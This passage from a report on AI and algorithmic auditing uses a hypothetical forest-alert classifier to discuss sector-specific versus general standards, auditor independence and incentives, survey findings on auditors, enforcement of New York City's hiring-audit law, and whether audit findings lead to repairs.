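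The agency might have lighter duties. California keeps an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems that its state agencies use, and officials might decide that forest alerts belong there. Auditors can learn from the inventory that a system exists, but a listing doesn't mean the system has been audited. Data-protection law may also require an impact assessment if the agency combines images with landholders' names.

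In practice, the quickest way to create a duty is to write it into the purchase contract. Before buying the classifier, the agency could require the vendor to supply test access and update histories, and could publicly commit to checking the classifier in the field every year. A legislature could set the same requirements for every such agency by adding a paragraph to its forest law. People disagree, though, about whether AI needs sector-specific rules like this.

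### Sector-specific or general standards

The case for sector-specific standards is that people who work in a field know which errors do damage and how to detect them. A standard for forest alerts could require the following:

- a random sample of land the system did not flag, with results weighted by area;
- an estimate of missed clearing, with its confidence interval;
- separate false-flag rates for small and large farms;
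- checks in both the wet and the dry season;
- a maximum for each error rate, which the forest authority would set after hearing from farmers and villagers.

A standard that had to cover several sectors, such as hospitals and banks, could require little more than "appropriate" testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) indirectly supports this. It describes evaluations that measure what assessors want as notoriously difficult to build, and notes that it is hard to predict how people will use AI in different settings. Both tasks are easier for a single setting.

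In 2026, EU lawmakers took machinery out of the group of products that must meet the AI Act's requirements directly, leaving most of the detail to machinery law. For other products, such as lifts and toys, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product rules protect people at least as well as the AI Act, so that overlapping duties can be limited.

The objection to sector rules is that they leave gaps and invite lobbying. Medical devices have a strong regulator and a rich industry that can afford to write standards, while satellite monitoring of small farms has neither. The firms that know a sector best also gain from mild rules. Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, asked the Commission to limit the high-risk class to AI that directly affects safety components and to exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". That may be sensible for invoicing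 software, but as an earlier section showed, a permit register that is updated late can cause as much trouble as the classifier, and it would look peripheral to anyone deciding in advance which components are high-risk.

General standards avoid those gaps. Hospitals and forest agencies both need the five records described earlier, from the model version to the outcome. A rule requiring everyone to keep them would cover a new use of AI from its first day, before a committee had met to write rules for it. Auditors could also work across sectors, which would give small agencies more auditors to choose from, and a vendor selling to ten sectors could keep one set of files.

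General standards are easy to satisfy without improving anything. Two forest agencies could hold the same ISO certificate even if one misses ten times as much clearing as the other. An auditor who knows the standard but doesn't know what an orchard looks like from above may accept an agency's explanation that its false flags are random.

General rules work best for records, auditors' access, incident reports and the competence of auditors, which vary little between fields. Measures, sampling methods and limits on error are better left to sector rules, because a general text has to use vague words like "appropriate". The weakness of this division is that someone has to write the sector rules and pay for them. Forest agencies would have an easier start, since mappers already have widely accepted methods for estimating what a map misses. But the agencies have no agreement on how much a system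 may miss, or on how many lawful farmers it may send an inspector to.

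## Auditor independence, incentives and follow-up

No law requires the hypothetical forest-alert agency to have an audit, so its director decides whether to order one. The director may also decide who carries it out, what it covers and who can read the report. A reader can judge an auditor's independence by asking who makes each of these decisions and who pays for the audit.

### Who chooses, pays, limits and publishes

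| | Internal team | Hired auditor | Public audit office | Uninvited outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The deployer | The deployer | The law, which names the office | Nobody; outsiders choose themselves |
| Who pays? | The deployer | The deployer | Taxpayers | Donors, universities or readers |
| Who limits the work? | Managers | The contract | The office's legal powers and budget | Whoever controls the data |
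| Who decides what to publish? | The deployer | Usually the deployer, through the contract | Usually the office | The outsider |

Two audits of recruitment software show how much the auditor's contract matters. When the consultancy ORCAA examined HireVue's assessments, HireVue released the report only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. Its competitor pymetrics let contractors from a university inspect its code, test it on deliberately biased data and publish what they found. But pymetrics funded the study, several of its employees were co-authors, and other researchers objected in an open letter when it advertised the work as a "third-party audit". *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) describes both cases.

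Outsiders who audit a system uninvited also have motives. A campaign group, for example, may pick the system that will make the best headline. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that auditors can guard against this by giving the target their method, data and code, because the target has a strong incentive to find mistakes.

The best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment that, for some plants, assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff recheck a sample of their readings. Auditors working under the usual arrangement systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Those working under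 the new rules reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell which mattered most, but a government agency commissioning AI audits could adopt all of them.

### The 2022 field scan

Costanza-Chock and colleagues wanted to know how AI auditors work and what hinders them. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing and interviewed 10 leading figures. They used the interviews to design a survey, sent it to contacts at all 189 organisations, and received 152 replies.

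Only 56 of the respondents had personally taken part in an audit. Of these, 12 had worked as internal auditors, 16 as hired auditors and 11 as uninvited outsiders. Ninety respondents were in the United States, and only one was in each of Africa, Asia and South America. The researchers also didn't systematically look for community groups that run their own audits.

Auditors were better at finding problems than at getting anyone to correct them:

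| What auditors reported | Share |
|---|---|
| They had recommended changes that nobody made | 80% |
| They lacked a commitment from the organisation to address problems by a set time | 65% |
| They lacked the power to require specific changes before launch | 53% |
| They lacked access to reports of harm after launch | 42% |

Eighty percent of auditors had seen organisations ignore at least some advice, but this figure doesn't measure how much advice was ignored. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical details, while 58 percent of hired auditors and 50 percent of outsiders did. These group percentages are rough because each group was small.

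The survey also found a gap between the practices auditors support and what they do. Of all respondents, 82 percent thought the law should require some disclosure of audit results. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Several cited client confidentiality. And 41 percent of auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk, but only two could point to a published method that did so.

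Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

- Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
- Notify people when an algorithm helps to make decisions about them.
- Require disclosure of the main findings so that other experts can review them.
- Make real-world harm part of the audit, with standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
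- Involve the people whom the system is most likely to harm.
- Evaluate auditors formally, and consider accrediting them.

Respondents disagreed most about involving affected people and accrediting auditors. Seventy-five of them ranked accreditation last among the possible regulations, and some worried that it would shut out journalists and community groups. California has since chosen a registry of auditors that doesn't require an exam.

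Ninety-five percent of respondents wanted compulsory audits, 53 percent for high-stakes systems only and 42 percent for every system. This support is weaker than it looks, because many respondents sell, study or campaign for audits. A survey of the organisations that would have to pay for them might have had different results.

### Why organisations don't commission audits

The auditors in the survey ranked organisations' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as their two biggest barriers. Interviewees attributed much of the unwillingness to lawyers. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit company Parity, said legal teams tend to think they have some protection if they don't know how much their models discriminate. An internal audit lead at a social media company said firms are also unwilling because they have to fix any problem they find.

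Later interviews suggest that this fear persists even after a client has paid for an audit. Several audit providers told Groves and colleagues (2024) that clients had declined to publish audits of hiring tools, although the law required them to. *Null Compliance* (2024), a companion study, explains why a lawyer might advise this. The city's fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit using the published figures could cost much more.

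Qualified staff are scarce too, as participants in NIST's workshops complained, and gaps in the available tools add to the cost.

It is often unclear whether a system's vendor or its deployer is responsible. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, each tends to blame the other, though 86 percent of their respondents held both responsible. The split between vendor and deployer also makes auditing harder. An employer that leases hiring software can order an audit of it, but neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the vendor's model and training data.

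Finally, organisations get little reward for looking for harms in their AI systems. In the survey, 89 percent agreed that companies act on ethical problems with AI only under public pressure. Public agencies can neglect audits too. A state comptroller's review found that none of the New York State agencies it examined had regularly audited its AI systems, as Werner (2025) reports in *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*.

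For a small environmental agency, staff time and skills are probably the tightest limits. Suppose the forest-alert agency has four inspectors who each work 220 days a year. At five points a day, visiting the 500 points on land mapped as intact would take 100 inspector-days, or about 11 percent of the yearly total. An agency that already reserves a fifth of its inspections for random sites could get much of this evidence without extra visits if the auditor selects those sites at random. The agency is also unlikely to employ anyone who can calculate a confidence interval. Ten agencies with the same classifier could share one auditor and one set of orchard tests, but each would still have to visit its own forest.

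Legal risk is a smaller worry. A farmer could cite a 55 percent false-flag rate when appealing a stop-work order, but the agency is unlikely to face anything like a discrimination suit against a large employer. Unclear responsibility is a serious problem but easy to prevent if the purchase contract specifies who tests, who repairs and who pays.

The lack of reward for auditing is harder to deal with. A director who orders an audit may have to answer a newspaper's questions about 132 fruitless trips, while a neighbouring director who uses the same classifier but orders no audit avoids such questions. A ministry could remove this disadvantage by auditing every agency on the same schedule.

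### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use an automated tool to assess candidates must commission a yearly audit of the tool's impact ratios, post a summary online and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with very unequal ratios complies by publishing them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law also leaves many decisions to the auditor, including how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor may leave out data from certain periods if the report discloses the omission.

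*Null Compliance* examined how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students, trained to search as job seekers would, checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The final count, which includes two reports that employers supplied afterwards, was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

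The study can't show whether the 95 percent of employers with missing reports broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their procedures. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that employers "can sort of unilaterally opt out of it." Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation.

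The forest-alert agency could exempt itself from a similar law just by writing that its officer gives the software's ranking the same weight as the permit register and the distance to the parcel. No single criterion would then outweigh the others.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the traditional threshold of 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below it. Selective publication could explain the difference. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of them get a ratio below 0.8. If all 50 with good results publish and only two of the others do, 96 percent of the public reports will be favourable. The researchers could not prove that this had happened, but they knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The reports also left out a fifth of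 the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

Little had changed a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) looked for every public audit under the law up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one.

### The comptroller's review of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The comptroller's staff had phoned the city's helpline with test complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of these calls never reached the department. Timko and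 Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that employers were complying.

The department also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, although it could have done both.

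All 32 companies had published something. An employer that had decided the law didn't apply to it was much less likely to be reviewed, so this kind of enforcement makes it safer for employers to publish nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators without relying on complaints, or to investigate all of the possible violations the comptroller had found. An employer that publishes nothing therefore still has little to fear, which is the law's main weakness. The department may become more active anyway. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect tougher enforcement from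 the department in general, since it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff.

The law has changed how some employers hire. One told the Cornell researchers that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that gave up the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unknown whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters also discriminate and don't have to publish their ratios.

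New York never really made audits compulsory, so its experience is a poor argument against compulsory audits. A forest law could avoid the same faults by listing the agencies it covers, setting a maximum for each error rate, and requiring every agency to file its report in one public place, where a missing report would be obvious.

### Whether findings lead to repairs

The best-known evidence that an audit can improve a product comes from Gender Shades, in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' face-analysis software on photographs of members of parliament. The software had to classify each face as male or female, and it made by far the most mistakes on women with darker skin. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

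| Company | First audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions that made far fewer errors. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, did worse than any of them. This suggests that public naming made a difference but that its effect didn't spread to competitors. The evidence isn't conclusive, since nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in the first audit. The repeat audit was also an easier test than one with new faces would have been, because it reused the same photographs and the companies could have tuned their products to them.

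Government audits have had a less visible effect. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that six of the nine algorithms failed the court's basic requirements. The office that handles identity data could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing on responsibilities with their suppliers. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

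According to the Netherlands Court of Audit, the minister responsible for digitisation acted immediately and promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. Two years later, the Court asked 70 government organisations about their AI for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 systems but had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of them. Only 5 percent of the systems were in the public register of algorithms. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The same year, the Dutch privacy regulator warned that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

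This shows that an audit of nine systems didn't get the rest of the government to examine its own, though the original six may have been repaired. An organisation that has never been audited can assume that the findings apply only to others, as Amazon could after Gender Shades.

Auditors need to go back to a deployer to learn whether it has carried out their advice. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller recommended changes to how New York City's government manages its own use of AI, and later checked on them. By April 2026 the city had made only some of the changes (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Listing more tools makes it clearer what the city uses, but it doesn't show that any of them works better.

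### The argument that audits legitimise harmful systems

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues that governments have put too much faith in audits.

Audits regulate procedure, so a company that must document and test a system can treat the work as a cost of doing business. A rule that forbids a practice might instead force the company to change its business. This helps explain why industry groups have welcomed voluntary frameworks and opposed binding rules.

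Nobody has settled which harms count, so a company or its auditor can choose the ones that threaten the company least. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks", a broad term that leaves them much of that choice. The consultancy Deloitte proposed to apply its own methods where the law specified none.

An audit also takes attention away from whether a system should exist. AI Now quotes Gansky and McDonald, who ask whether a system would be just even if it performed its task perfectly. At Corbett, a flawless classifier would only have made pictures of women easier to find. The same objection applies to Gender Shades, because face analysis that works equally well on everyone is also more useful for surveillance.

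Audits put the work on the people with the fewest resources. If the law gives researchers access to a platform's data but leaves the auditing to them, a few academics have to find the harms that a rich company caused. Asking affected communities to take part can add to their burden without giving them any control over the outcome. Companies can also decide which researchers get data, or ask to review a paper before publication.

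The New York law fits much of this description. It sets no threshold, employers decide whether it applies to them, and job seekers are expected to protect themselves by reading tables of ratios. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report. None of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply, but an employer that posts one can still say an independent expert has examined its software.

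Internal audits also depend on teams that the company can disband. AI Now notes that after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dissolved its ethics team, which had published an audit of Twitter's image-cropping software. It also notes that Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

### When audits have changed something

AI Now's own examples show that an audit can supply evidence to people who want to restrict a system as well as to those who want to sell it. AI Now credits Gender Shades and ProPublica's work with a pivotal part in campaigns against AI-related harms. It also speaks well of narrow inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel website Trivago. The inspectors had a clear legal standard and could question executives and take the company to court.

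The audits that led to changes produced findings specific enough to make clear what needed to improve. A finding that software misclassifies one darker-skinned woman in three is harder to ignore than a report on "fairness risks". The organisations could also afford the remedy. Microsoft could retrain a model, and Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. An audit that threatens a company's main source of income will meet more resistance.

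The companies also faced outside pressure to act, from publicity in the case of Gender Shades and from a court in the case of Trivago. Publicity works best on well-known companies, so it would have little effect on a regional forest agency or its vendor. For them, the pressure needs to come from a ministry or legislature that can withhold money or suspend the system.

These conditions answer the complaint that audits are empty procedure, but they only partly answer the complaint about legitimacy. An auditor who can report only on error rates cannot conclude that an agency should stop using a system that works as intended. The terms of the audit should allow that conclusion, and the report should state which questions the auditor did not examine. Where people object to a system's purpose, as some of the women at Corbett might, the decision whether to use it belongs to a legislature or a court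 and should not rest on accuracy alone.

The forest ministry could meet most of these conditions with a few rules. It would assign each agency an auditor at random from a list and pay the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. The auditor would be allowed to add questions after talking to farmers and villagers. The full report would become public after 30 days, with names and locations removed and the agency's reply attached. The agency would have to accept or reject each recommendation in writing and give a date for each one it accepts. After six months, the auditor would return with new orchard pictures and a new sample of parcels. If the agency had missed its dates or the classifier still failed, the ministry would decide whether to suspend automatic flags on small farms.

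To keep the burden off the people the system affects, the ministry should pay farmers and villagers for the days they spend with the auditor, as it pays the auditor. It should also make the agency responsible for finding the errors, so that a farmer who never files a complaint benefits as much as one who does.
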